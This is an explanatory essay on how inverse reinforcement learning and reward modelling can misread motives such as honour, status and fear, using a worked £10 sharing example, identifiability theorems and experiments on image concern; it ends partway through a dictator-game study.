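# Whether inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling misread honour, status and fear

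## How a machine infers what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and reward modelling are machine-learning methods that estimate what people value from the choices they make. Engineers use them because it is very hard to write a formula for considerate driving or a good answer to a question. People who can't write the formula can still drive, or pick the better of two answers, and from enough of these choices a program can infer numbers that would explain them.

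Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how wants lead to choices. The usual assumption is that people choose what they value most, with some error. But people also act to be well thought of, to outrank a rival, or because they are afraid. Whether inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling misread these choices depends on the details of how the methods work.

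### States, actions and rewards

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* is the situation at one moment, which for a taxi driver might include the taxi's location, the traffic and the remaining fuel. An *action* is something the decision-maker can do in that state, such as turning left. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how much a person values it; economists call this utility. A *Markov decision process* combines these three with the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, which gives rewards less weight the further off they are.

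The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Suppose a left turn into a slow street loses 2 points now but leads to a state worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The turn is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, and a good driver takes it unless another action is worth more. A *policy* is a plan that specifies an action, or the probability of each action, for every state.

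Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy. The reward is easy to specify in chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They took a policy as given, assumed it was optimal, and looked for the reward function behind it. Two of their three algorithms need the whole policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, each a single run of states and actions. They recognised that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and added rules of thumb for choosing among them.

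Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, use the term *behavioural model* for what a method assumes about the link between a person's reward function and their behaviour. Three such models are common. The first assumes that the person always acts optimally, which describes real drivers poorly because they miss turnings. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the person chooses better options exponentially more often. The third, causal entropy maximisation, also mixes pursuit of reward with randomness. In their view, all three essentially treat people as noisily optimal, and they cite evidence that real human data differ observably from data simulated under these assumptions.

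### The Boltzmann rule and a £10 choice

Most of the methods that matter here use the Boltzmann rule. The probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(β × value of a) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

where exp is the exponential function and β measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. With two options only the gap in value counts: at β = 1, a gap of one point means that the person picks the better option 73% of the time, and a gap of five points raises this to 99%.

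Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a justification for the Boltzmann rule in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Suppose a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the Boltzmann rule is the most random of them, so using it adds as few assumptions as possible. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

The analyst also has to decide what the reward may depend on. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), treated reward as a weighted sum of known *features* (measurable aspects of the situation), so the algorithm only has to find the weights.

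An invented example shows the whole procedure. A person repeatedly receives £10 and can either keep it all or split it £5/£5 with a stranger. They split it 80% of the time. The analyst supposes that

reward = own money + w × the other's money

and wants to know w. Keeping the money is worth 10. Splitting it is worth 5 + 5w, so the gap in favour of splitting is 5w − 5. If β is 1 per pound, the Boltzmann rule makes the odds of splitting exp(5w − 5). The observed odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Hence ln 4 = 5w − 5, and since ln 4 is about 1.386, w is about 1.28. On this reading the person values a pound in the stranger's pocket as much as £1.28 in their own.

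The result depends on the analyst's assumed value of β. The same choices give w = 1.14 with β = 2 and w = 1.55 with β = 0.5. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred reward.

Even one choice is evidence of what a person wants. Jeon and colleagues write the inference as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new data. Suppose the analyst initially thinks the person is equally likely to be selfish (w = 0) or to have w = 1.28. At β = 1, a selfish person would split the money only about 0.7% of the time, while someone with w = 1.28 would split it 80% of the time. If the person splits the money once, the probability that they are selfish falls from 50% to under 1%.

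IRL proper applies the same logic to long sequences of choices, so the value of an action includes everything it leads to. Many algorithms must solve the decision problem again for each candidate reward function, which takes most of the computing. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, comes from Google Maps, whose researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. It captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its routes scored 16–24% better on a global measure of route quality.

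### From demonstrations to ratings

Learning from demonstrations requires somebody who can do the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method that would also work for simulated robots that people could not easily control, so they had people judge the robot's behaviour instead. A contractor watched two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from these picks while reinforcement learning trained the robot to score well on it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a backflip.

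Their formula for the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 was

P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards of the clips. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea, with the difference between two players' points giving an estimate of who will win. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that the contractor answered at random, because people slip even when one clip is plainly better.

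Reward modelling is now best known from language models, where it is the second step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these choices. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. RLHF is one part of the training that follows a model's first pass over raw text, along with training on worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

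For each comparison, fitting penalises the reward model by −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator picked. If annotators prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln 4, or about 1.386, the same number as in the £10 example. The penalty depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Some annotators grade how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers have often reduced the grade to "better" or "worse" before fitting.

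The number recurs because, with two options and β = 1, the Boltzmann rule is the Bradley–Terry formula. Jeon and colleagues treat a comparison as a choice between the two things on the screen, and a demonstration as an implicit choice among all the trajectories the person could have taken. Switching a robot off also fits the scheme, as a choice between the robot stopping and carrying on. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still applies the rule to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, and still models reward as a weighted sum of features. Lambert considers RLHF and IRL highly related problems, but notes that the RLHF literature makes little mention of IRL. If the rule gives the wrong motive for sharing money, it may also give the wrong motive for preferring an answer, apart from any doubts about what ratings measure.

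### Why anyone wants the reward

Econometricians had arrived at the same equations earlier and independently. Their work was on *dynamic discrete choice*, in which people choose repeatedly from a limited number of options. In 1987, building on Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, Rust derived the Boltzmann formula for sequences of choices under the name multinomial logit. Rawat and Rust show that a leading version of IRL is almost identical to the dynamic discrete choice model.

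IRL researchers and economists differ on where the randomness in people's choices comes from. IRL researchers usually put it in the behaviour itself. Economists suppose that the person always takes the best option but weighs things the observer cannot see, such as an errand on the way home. Their standard model treats these unseen influences as random shocks that average zero and do not persist from one choice to the next. A steady wish for approval cannot safely be counted among them, because it pushes the same way every time.

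A program that only has to predict behaviour in familiar conditions doesn't need a reward function. It can copy what people do, which machine-learning researchers call imitation learning and which resembles what economists call a reduced-form model. A reward function becomes useful when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. The tax had varied so little that past data gave almost no indication of what a cut would do. Rust and four co-authors therefore estimated what car owners want and computed how they would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce carbon emissions. A record of purchases alone could not have shown who would be better off, because that depends on what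 people value.

AI researchers infer reward functions for a similar reason. A reward function can guide a machine through situations that no demonstrator met, and Ng and Russell thought it often described behaviour much more compactly than the policy itself.

A fitted reward function can forecast choices that haven't been observed, but the £10 example shows that those forecasts can be implausible. Suppose the person must now either keep the £10 or hand over all of it. Knowing that they split the money 80% of the time isn't enough to predict this new choice. Under the fitted reward function, giving everything is worth 10 × 1.28 = 12.8 and keeping it is worth 10, so the function predicts that the person will give away the entire sum about 94% of the time. Few people would believe that of anyone they know, even though the function fits the original choices perfectly.

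### Maximising something, and maximising money

Arguments about these methods often conflate the assumption that people maximise something, at least roughly, with the assumption that what they maximise is material, meaning money, goods, time or bodily comfort for themselves. Only the first assumption is part of the methods.

A reward function can attach a number to anything. A man who would rather die than break his word counts as a maximiser if breaking his word has a lower number than dying. Lambert traces the justification for such numbers to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which states that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if to maximise the expected value of some utility. None of these conditions concerns money. The value of w in the £10 model already reflects a non-material motive, because a person with only material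 motives would have w = 0.

When a material assumption does enter, it usually enters through the choice of features. The analyst in the example listed the person's own money and the stranger's money but left out whether anyone was watching, which the Boltzmann rule did not require. A neural reward model needs no such list, but its input is usually only the prompt and the answer, so it also lacks information about the annotator's own situation.

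Three non-material motives are especially easy to leave out. *Honour* is the wish to be thought well of, by others or by oneself. *Status* is the wish to rank above other people, however much one has. *Fear* is the response to a possible harm, and it can change what a person dislikes, what they expect to happen or how they decide. Someone who splits the £10 for fear of looking greedy may also do so 80% of the time, and the same calculation would give w = 1.28.

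## What it means to misattribute a motive

Suppose the person in the £10 example cares nothing for the stranger, so w is 0, but enjoys being seen to share as much as having another £6.39. With somebody watching, keeping the money is worth 10 and splitting it is worth 5 + 6.39 = 11.39. The gap is 1.39, or ln 4, so at β = 1 this person splits the money 80% of the time. A person with w = 1.28 does the same, so we can't distinguish the two from choices they make while somebody is watching, however many we observe.

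When nobody is watching, splitting is worth only 5 to the person who likes to be seen, and they do it about 0.7% of the time. The learner (the program that fits the reward function) has no feature for an audience, so it still predicts that they will split 80% of the time. This is misattribution because the learner attributed the choice to a motive that did not produce it, even though it predicted every watched choice as well as possible.

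### When the mistake matters

If the person always has an audience and the sum is always £10, the mistake doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to predict or copy the choice. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this use of IRL from its use in finding out what somebody wants. Only the second use requires the inferred reward to match the person's real intentions.

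Changing the sum of money also exposes the error, even if the audience stays the same. If the sum doubles to £20, the fitted reward function predicts that the person will split it 94% of the time. But if the pleasure of being seen is still worth £6.39, the person will split it only 2.6% of the time, because sharing now costs £10.

Misattributing a motive can also cause harm without any failed prediction. A machine that managed this person's money in private and took w = 1.28 as a measure of what they want would give their windfalls to strangers, and the person would get nothing they care about in return. The machine could still predict accurately how they behave in company.

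Extra data helps only if it records the relevant conditions, such as whether each choice had an audience. If half the choices had one but nobody noted which, the data would show a person who splits the money 40% of the time, and the learner would infer w = 0.92, which is wrong both with and without an audience. If 99 choices in 100 had an audience, it would infer w = 1.27 and be badly wrong only about the one choice made without an audience. Training that scores a model on its predictions would barely penalise the wrong explanation.

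### Four sources of the same 80%

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits part of the situation, the learned reward can absorb the person's beliefs or constraints. Here the omitted feature is the audience, and w absorbed its value.

The learner may instead be wrong about what the person believes. Suppose the person cares only about their own money, but thinks there is about a 64% chance that anyone who keeps all £10 will have to hand it back. Keeping is then worth £3.61 on average and splitting is worth £5, so the gap is again 1.39. If the learner assumes the person knows nobody will check, it mistakes an unfounded fear of losing the money for generosity.

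The decision rule may be wrong as well. Someone who splits out of habit 60% of the time, and otherwise tosses a coin, also splits 80% of the time overall. They never weigh the options, but the Boltzmann rule still gives w = 1.28. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when behaviour does not come from the assumed decision model, the reward the model implies is still well defined but need not be the person's own.

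Finally, the learner may mistake the effect of a temporary situation for a lasting preference. For example, the stranger has just found the person's lost keys, and w really is 1.28 that afternoon. The fitted reward is accurate for that afternoon but does not describe the person's usual preferences.

| What produces the 80% | What then changes | Real rate of splitting | Rate predicted from w = 1.28 |
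|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure in being seen to share | Nobody is watching | 0.7% | 80% |
| A belief that people who keep the money may lose it | The person learns that nobody checks | 0.7% | 80% |
| Habit and a coin toss | The sum doubles to £20 | 80% | 94% |
| Gratitude for a favour | A week passes | 0.7% | 80% |

Learners can also be mistaken about which options a person had. For example, someone who shares money under threat may not have been free to keep it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues which found that mistakes about a person's options are sometimes catastrophic.

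All of these are cases of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model and the way the behaviour arises. They differ from the ambiguity that remains even when the model is right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, under the correct decision model, behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", an arbitrary number attached to each state. An analyst can add to every reward the discounted potential of the state the person enters, minus the potential of the state they leave, without changing any choice, because the additions cancel out along the way. This ambiguity does little harm in an unchanged environment, since every plan keeps its place in the ranking, whereas crediting a vain person with generosity changes what the analyst thinks they want.

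### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the motive

A learner that assumes a decision rule may assume the wrong one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the learner cannot avoid this by inferring the rule and the reward together from behaviour alone, because behaviour does not contain enough information.

Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour a *planner*. It includes the person's biases and mistakes as well as their good sense. They model a person as a pair of one planner and one reward function, and a pair fits if applying the planner to the reward function yields the observed behaviour. They assume the learner has complete information about the environment and about what the person would do in every possible state, so further observation would add nothing.

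Every reward function fits the person's behaviour, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and lists what the person does. The person might love strangers, hate them or care only about the colour of the banknotes. Using a theorem from Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever policy a machine adopts without knowing the reward, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Watching a person who acts optimally in many environments can reduce more familiar ambiguities, but it need not reduce this one, because the planner's list can cover those environments too.

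Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair. Any pair that fits also gives the behaviour, since one only has to run the planner on the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

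- a planner that ignores the reward and reproduces the behaviour, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

On these accounts the person wants nothing, never makes a mistake, or always makes one. A believable account must include much more, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price somebody will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that much of this information is not in the behaviour. For instance, they note that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. If they are right, preferring simpler accounts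 leads away from the believable one. They offer this part of their argument as a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a believable account.

A preference for simpler explanations provably cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite, provided the programming language used to measure simplicity can express a few basic operations briefly. If a planner and a reward function together fit the observed behaviour, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before using them. The behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer.

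In the £10 choice, suppose splitting has a reward of 1, keeping has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the option with the higher reward, so the person splits. In the reversed pair, splitting has a reward of −1, keeping still has 0, and the planner picks the option with the lower reward, so the person splits again. The first person wants to share, while the second wants not to but always does what they want least.

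Opposite motives can fit the same behaviour even without a perverse planner. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and judge from his manner that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, and Alice is acting sensibly under either. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching her play a hand where she knows Bob's cards could show which motive she has, but they think anyone who reads another person's behaviour this way is already making many assumptions.

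### People tell motives apart all the time

People judge each other's motives and failings every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that were not learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

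*Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong that builds on the same result, attributes the agreement to a capacity for empathy that varies little between people. The same capacity leads people to see motives in the weather and the stock market. According to the post, this suggests that the capacity comes from human evolution rather than pure logic, so aliens might judge human motives in ways that humans would call wrong, no matter how much information the aliens had.

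A commenter on the post objected that no special faculty is needed, since people learn the word "doorknob" from a few examples, and aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" the same way, from labelled cases and plenty of unlabelled video. The post's author replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas motives are interpretations that people place on behaviour.

The commenter's proposal seems workable to me only in the engineering sense. It does not refute the theorem, because a label adds information that behaviour lacks.

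Labels are also least reliable for the motives at issue here. Someone who shares to look generous has a strong reason to label the act as generosity.

### How much error the usual models can stand

In practice, analysts keep an assumption about how people decide and hope it is close enough. In a 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate worked out which departures from the assumption still leave the learner with an acceptable reward function, given unlimited data. The looser of their two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same best plans as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank all plans in the same order.

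Assuming that people always act optimally allows for no error under either standard. In the £10 example, under this assumption, a person who always splits the money must have a w of at least 1. If they keep it even once, both options must be equally good to them, so w must be exactly 1.

The Boltzmann model does better. It meets the looser standard whenever the person takes every action sometimes and the truly best actions most often. Under the stricter standard, only its β can be wrong. In the £10 example, a wrong β moved w between 1.14 and 1.55, but splitting ranked higher each time.

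This tolerance covers people who are clumsier or more careful than the analyst assumed, but not someone who splits the £10 to be seen doing so, if the analyst wants to know how much they value the stranger's money. With w = 0, the best action is to keep the £10, but they take that action least often.

Neither model is reliable if it assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities for what follows each action. Suppose a good name would be worth £10 to someone next year, but they decline to pay £5 for it now because their discount factor of 0.4 makes it worth only £4 today. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the good name would be worth less than £5.56 to them next year. The learner can just as easily assume the wrong probabilities, since a person who expects a check that will never happen is acting on different probabilities from the learner's.

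Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023. Their paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all plans alike. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, at which two reward functions have almost nothing in common. The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities.

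Small differences in behaviour can be just as misleading. At β = 1, a person who splits the money 51% of the time slightly prefers splitting, and one who splits it 49% of the time slightly prefers keeping it. Their rankings are opposite even though they behave almost identically. The distance measure does not reflect how strongly people care, so mistaking one person's preferences for the other's counts as the largest possible error, even though both are almost indifferent. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is quite strong and that another might permit weaker guarantees.

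### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too began with a negative result. Where actions vary continuously, as with steering, they could take any set of observations and construct a person who differs very slightly from the assumed model but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, because it alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data.

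They then ruled out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for chocolate rises, a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must never switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × error in the human model

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The error in the human model is the average gap between what the person does and what the model would predict if it had the true reward. A better model of people then guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

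Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people who overestimated their control or cared too much about the near future. They also recorded ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that modelled them as near-perfect pilots gave a wrong estimate of where they were trying to land. As the researchers moved its model of the players closer to their real behaviour, the estimate gradually improved.

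Skalse and Abate object that the squared error is a poor guide because two reward functions can differ very little by that measure and still rank plans in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide, and mostly don't examine log-concavity. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that anyone who relies on the limit when its condition fails could get a catastrophically bad answer without knowing it.

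Hidden motives create a further difficulty, because the limit is tight only if the model predicts well *given the true reward*. In the £10 example, the true w is 0. At that value, the learner's model predicts splitting 0.7% of the time, but the real rate is 80%. The analyst sees no sign of this huge error because the predictions are perfect at w = 1.28. The *Lunar Lander* players were bad at reaching a goal on the learner's list, which is a milder problem than a goal missing from the list.

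Including the right kind of motive in the model may matter more than measuring it exactly. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality badly damaged inference, but that a model with the right type of bias often did much better even when its parameters were wrong. The same is true in the £10 example. If the analyst includes the audience but values it at £5 instead of £6.39, the inferred w drops from 1.28 to 0.28, and the predicted rate of splitting in private is 2.6%, close to the real 0.7%.

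### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have added guarantees for particular cases. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the requirement that the person follow the assumed model exactly for their true reward. If a reward function close to the true one explains their behaviour, the learned one carries over to new conditions about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. The guarantee depends on that closeness, and a value of 1.28 is far from 0 even though it explains the watched choices perfectly.

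*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still learning how to get what they want. It proves that some methods can recover their preferences in some settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

Another response is to predict a range rather than a single answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives limits on what an agent might do when its past behaviour fits many accounts of how it sees the world. In the £10 example, this approach would replace the 80% forecast for an unwatched choice with a range from 0.7% to 80%. The range is less useful for planning, but it shows the analyst that the audience might matter.

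### What the theorems leave open

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an analyst cannot recover a person's reward function from behaviour and a preference for simplicity alone. Their theorem does not establish how much more the analyst needs. They hoped that, given a few assumptions about planner and reward, the analyst could infer the rest from data. Some methods try to supply the missing information by varying the situation or by learning how people decide.

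The theorem also covers only evidence from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the details of Alice's reasoning could reveal whether she wants money or Bob, if an observer knew what each step stood for. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* cites a later argument that even a person's complete algorithm would not be enough by itself to reveal what they want. The two positions are compatible, because an observer who knows what each step stands for has already interpreted the algorithm.

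Skalse and Abate's negative results concern guarantees across a wide range of reward functions. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the range might remove some of the troublesome cases, as long as it still includes the true reward function. A learner without such a guarantee may still be right most of the time.

How often this inference is right depends on people's motives, which can't be established by a theorem. The estimate w = 1.28 is a reasonable measure of how much people care about strangers if hardly anyone shares £10 for the sake of an audience, but a poor one if most people do. Finding out requires experiments that vary who is watching.

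## Honour and reputation as wishes about what others believe

Honour, in the strict sense, is a claim to respect that a person can lose, for instance by leaving an insult unanswered. It is one form of image concern, the general wish to be thought well of. *A Bumpy Train Ride* (IJzerman, van Dijk and Gallucci, 2007) defines honour as people's value in their own eyes and in the eyes of others. It adds that social esteem matters more in honour cultures than in individualistic ones.

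Several motives besides honour lead people to answer insults. Suppose a stranger insults a man in a bar, in a town he will never visit again. If he wants a reputation for its later benefits, he can let the insult pass, since none of the witnesses will ever do business with him. If he cares about his honour, he answers because the witnesses will otherwise think less of him, and he minds that even though he'll never see them again. A man defending his self-respect would answer even if nobody else were there to hear the insult. A man following a norm answers because it is the custom where he comes from, whatever anyone thinks of him.

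In practice, these motives mix. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues (1996), in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, trace the honour culture of the American South to herding. Thieves could take all of a herder's wealth and the law was far away, so a man who let an insult pass marked himself as easy to rob. Defending his honour at first helped deter theft, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that the honour culture outlasted herding because people kept enforcing it socially. Custom can also require acts that protect a person's reputation. *Saving face*, a paper on reciprocity, notes that Chinese social customs emphasise returning gifts publicly, so someone who does so may be protecting their name or just following the custom.

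When people seek a reputation for later gain, inverse reinforcement learning can already represent it as future money, provided the learner has the right discount factor. People pursue this kind of reputation with some skill. *Recursive Mind Reading Is Adapted to Reputation Management* (2025) found that people in an economic game with 87 participants changed their strategy depending on whether observers could see their reputational motives. Honour is harder to represent because the person wants others' good opinion for its own sake.

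### Why the state has to include beliefs

A reward function over physical states assigns one number to each arrangement of people, money and objects. In the £10 example, the person who likes to be seen sharing values a split at 11.39 with an audience and 5 without one. The money ends up in the same hands both times, so no function of the money alone can return both numbers.

Recording whether there is an audience does not solve the problem, because audiences differ in what they already believe. Suppose the person's utility is their own money plus £7.75 times the probability the observer assigns to the person being generous. The observer initially assigns 50%, and expects generous people to split the money 80% of the time and selfish people 0.7% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a split raises the observer's probability to 99%, while keeping the money lowers it to 17%. The difference is worth about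 £6.39 to the person, who therefore splits 80% of the time, as before.

If the observer is instead a friend who is already 99% sure that the person is generous, splitting the money makes the friend almost certain, and keeping it only lowers the friend's probability to 95%. Splitting therefore improves the friend's opinion by an amount worth about 37p to the person, but costs them £5. They will split about 1% of the time, hardly more often than when they are alone. A learner with only a yes-or-no feature for an audience would predict the same behaviour in front of the friend as in front of the stranger.

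Game theorists call this *belief-dependent utility*. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced a general framework for it, called psychological games, in which a player's payoff depends directly on beliefs as well as actions. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg later gave the example of a taxi passenger who wants to tip exactly what she thinks the driver expects. Her utility depends on her belief about the driver's expectation, and that belief may be wrong.

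The remedy is to enlarge the state to include what the person thinks the observer believes. A reward function can then assign the two splits different values, and the Boltzmann rule works as before. Beliefs are presumably physical states of the brain, but no learner has a record of them, and a log of someone's choices rarely shows what they thought other people believed. An analyst who can assume any beliefs can explain almost any choice, so experiments have to manipulate the beliefs.

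### The delivery task

Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Taking others for granted*, did this with a computer game. Their model of the player is

utility = s × own reward + w × partner's reward − d × gap

where s, w and d are weights. The gap is the distance between what the partner will believe about the player's w after seeing the action and what the player wants the partner to believe. Btesh and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when the two match. The player works out the partner's new belief by Bayes' rule and then picks an action by the Boltzmann rule.

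Three predictions follow for someone who isn't generous but wants to seem so. They should make less effort when the partner already thinks well of them, because there is little left to improve. They should also make less effort when the partner's mind is made up, because nothing they do will change it. When nobody can see them, they should act on their own preferences.

In the game, 99 British and American participants had to get to a work meeting. On the way, a cartoon character asked them to deliver something, such as a letter, to a friend in another village. If they took the long road, which ran through the village, the character would know that the item had arrived, but they would be very late and miss the meeting. If they took the short road, they would reach the meeting on time, but the character would know that they had not delivered the item. If they took the middle road, the character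 couldn't tell whether they had delivered it, since they could either deliver it and be late or skip the delivery and be only slightly late.

The character's face showed how much it trusted the participant to care about the delivery. Its colour showed how easily it changed its mind, which participants had learned over practice weeks of five deliveries each. The analysis used ten single choices made after the practice, one for each combination of three levels of trust and three levels of stubbornness, and one with the character absent.

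| Character's state | Participants who delivered |
|---|---|
| Opinion changes easily | 79% |
| Opinion changes less easily | 69% |
| Opinion never changes | 63% |
| Trust is low | 77% |
| Trust is neutral | 79% |
| Trust is already high | 50% |

All three predictions held. Participants also hurried more when the character was absent. Their average fell from 2.87 to 1.92 on a scale from 1 (on time) to 4 (very late).

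A learner without the gap term would have to attribute these differences to how much participants cared about each character. Under the Boltzmann rule, delivering 79% of the time means delivery is worth 1.32 points more than the alternative, and delivering 50% of the time means the two are worth the same. The learner would therefore infer that people care less about those who trust them. When Btesh and colleagues removed the gap term, their model explained 25% of the variation in choices, compared with 62% with all three terms. When they instead removed concern for the partner's reward, it explained 54%. Participants probably did have some of that concern, because many delivered by the middle road, where the character would never know.

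The model explained 76% of the variation for one group of 49 participants but only 22% for the other 50, who paid more attention to whether the character's mind could change.

Everyone in this game received £4.50 whatever they chose, and the boss, the meeting and the letter were imaginary, so the results show how people weigh a good opinion against an imagined inconvenience. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and they note that a face is an imprecise sign of trust, since we can trust someone and still be annoyed with them.

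They also acknowledge that participants may have learned in practice which road to take for which character. This is a particular concern because the printed rule for updating the character's opinion leaves it unchanged after the short road. If the program followed that rule exactly, participants would have seen trusting characters stay happy when the item never arrived, and the 50% might partly reflect what they learned from that.

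### The same choice, watched and unwatched

In a follow-up, *Action understanding with presentational goals*, Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg (2026) studied the reverse question of what people infer from such behaviour. They showed 100 American participants 16 picture stories about three characters. In one story, Red and Green both prefer apples, and Red chooses first from one apple and one orange. Red takes the apple when Purple is away, but takes the orange and leaves the apple for Green when Purple is watching.

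Participants concluded that Red wanted Purple's good opinion, but were less sure whether Red actually liked Green. A learner that recorded only the fruit would infer from one apple and one orange that Red likes both equally.

In the model, Purple's belief can't change while Purple is away. The image term is then the same for every fruit, so Red's choice depends only on Red's taste in fruit and feelings about Green. Comparing the watched and unwatched scenes therefore separates Red's concern for image from the other motives, at least when the audience is the only difference between the scenes. In another story, Red does the reverse, leaving the apple for Green in private but taking it in front of Purple, and participants concluded that Red liked Green and wanted to hide it.

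The model's inferences about the impression Red wanted to make agreed closely with the participants' (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was only 0.52 for how much Red cared about making that impression. After seeing this poor result, the researchers changed the model's interpretation of the question and added a rule of thumb under which some people answer "very much" whenever Red's choice changes in front of Purple. The correlation then rose to 0.97. Since Red is fictional, these figures measure agreement with human readers of the story, who could all be wrong about a real person.

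### Paying to leave unseen

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, had tested the same idea with real money in the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides a sum with an anonymous receiver, who has to accept the division. Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University each divided $10. The receivers were in the room but did not yet know about the game. The researchers then let each dictator either keep to the division or take $9 and leave, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never hear of the game.

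Eleven of the 40 took the $9. Someone who cares only about money should refuse it, since they could have kept $10, and so should someone who cares about the receiver, since they could have kept $9 and given away $1.

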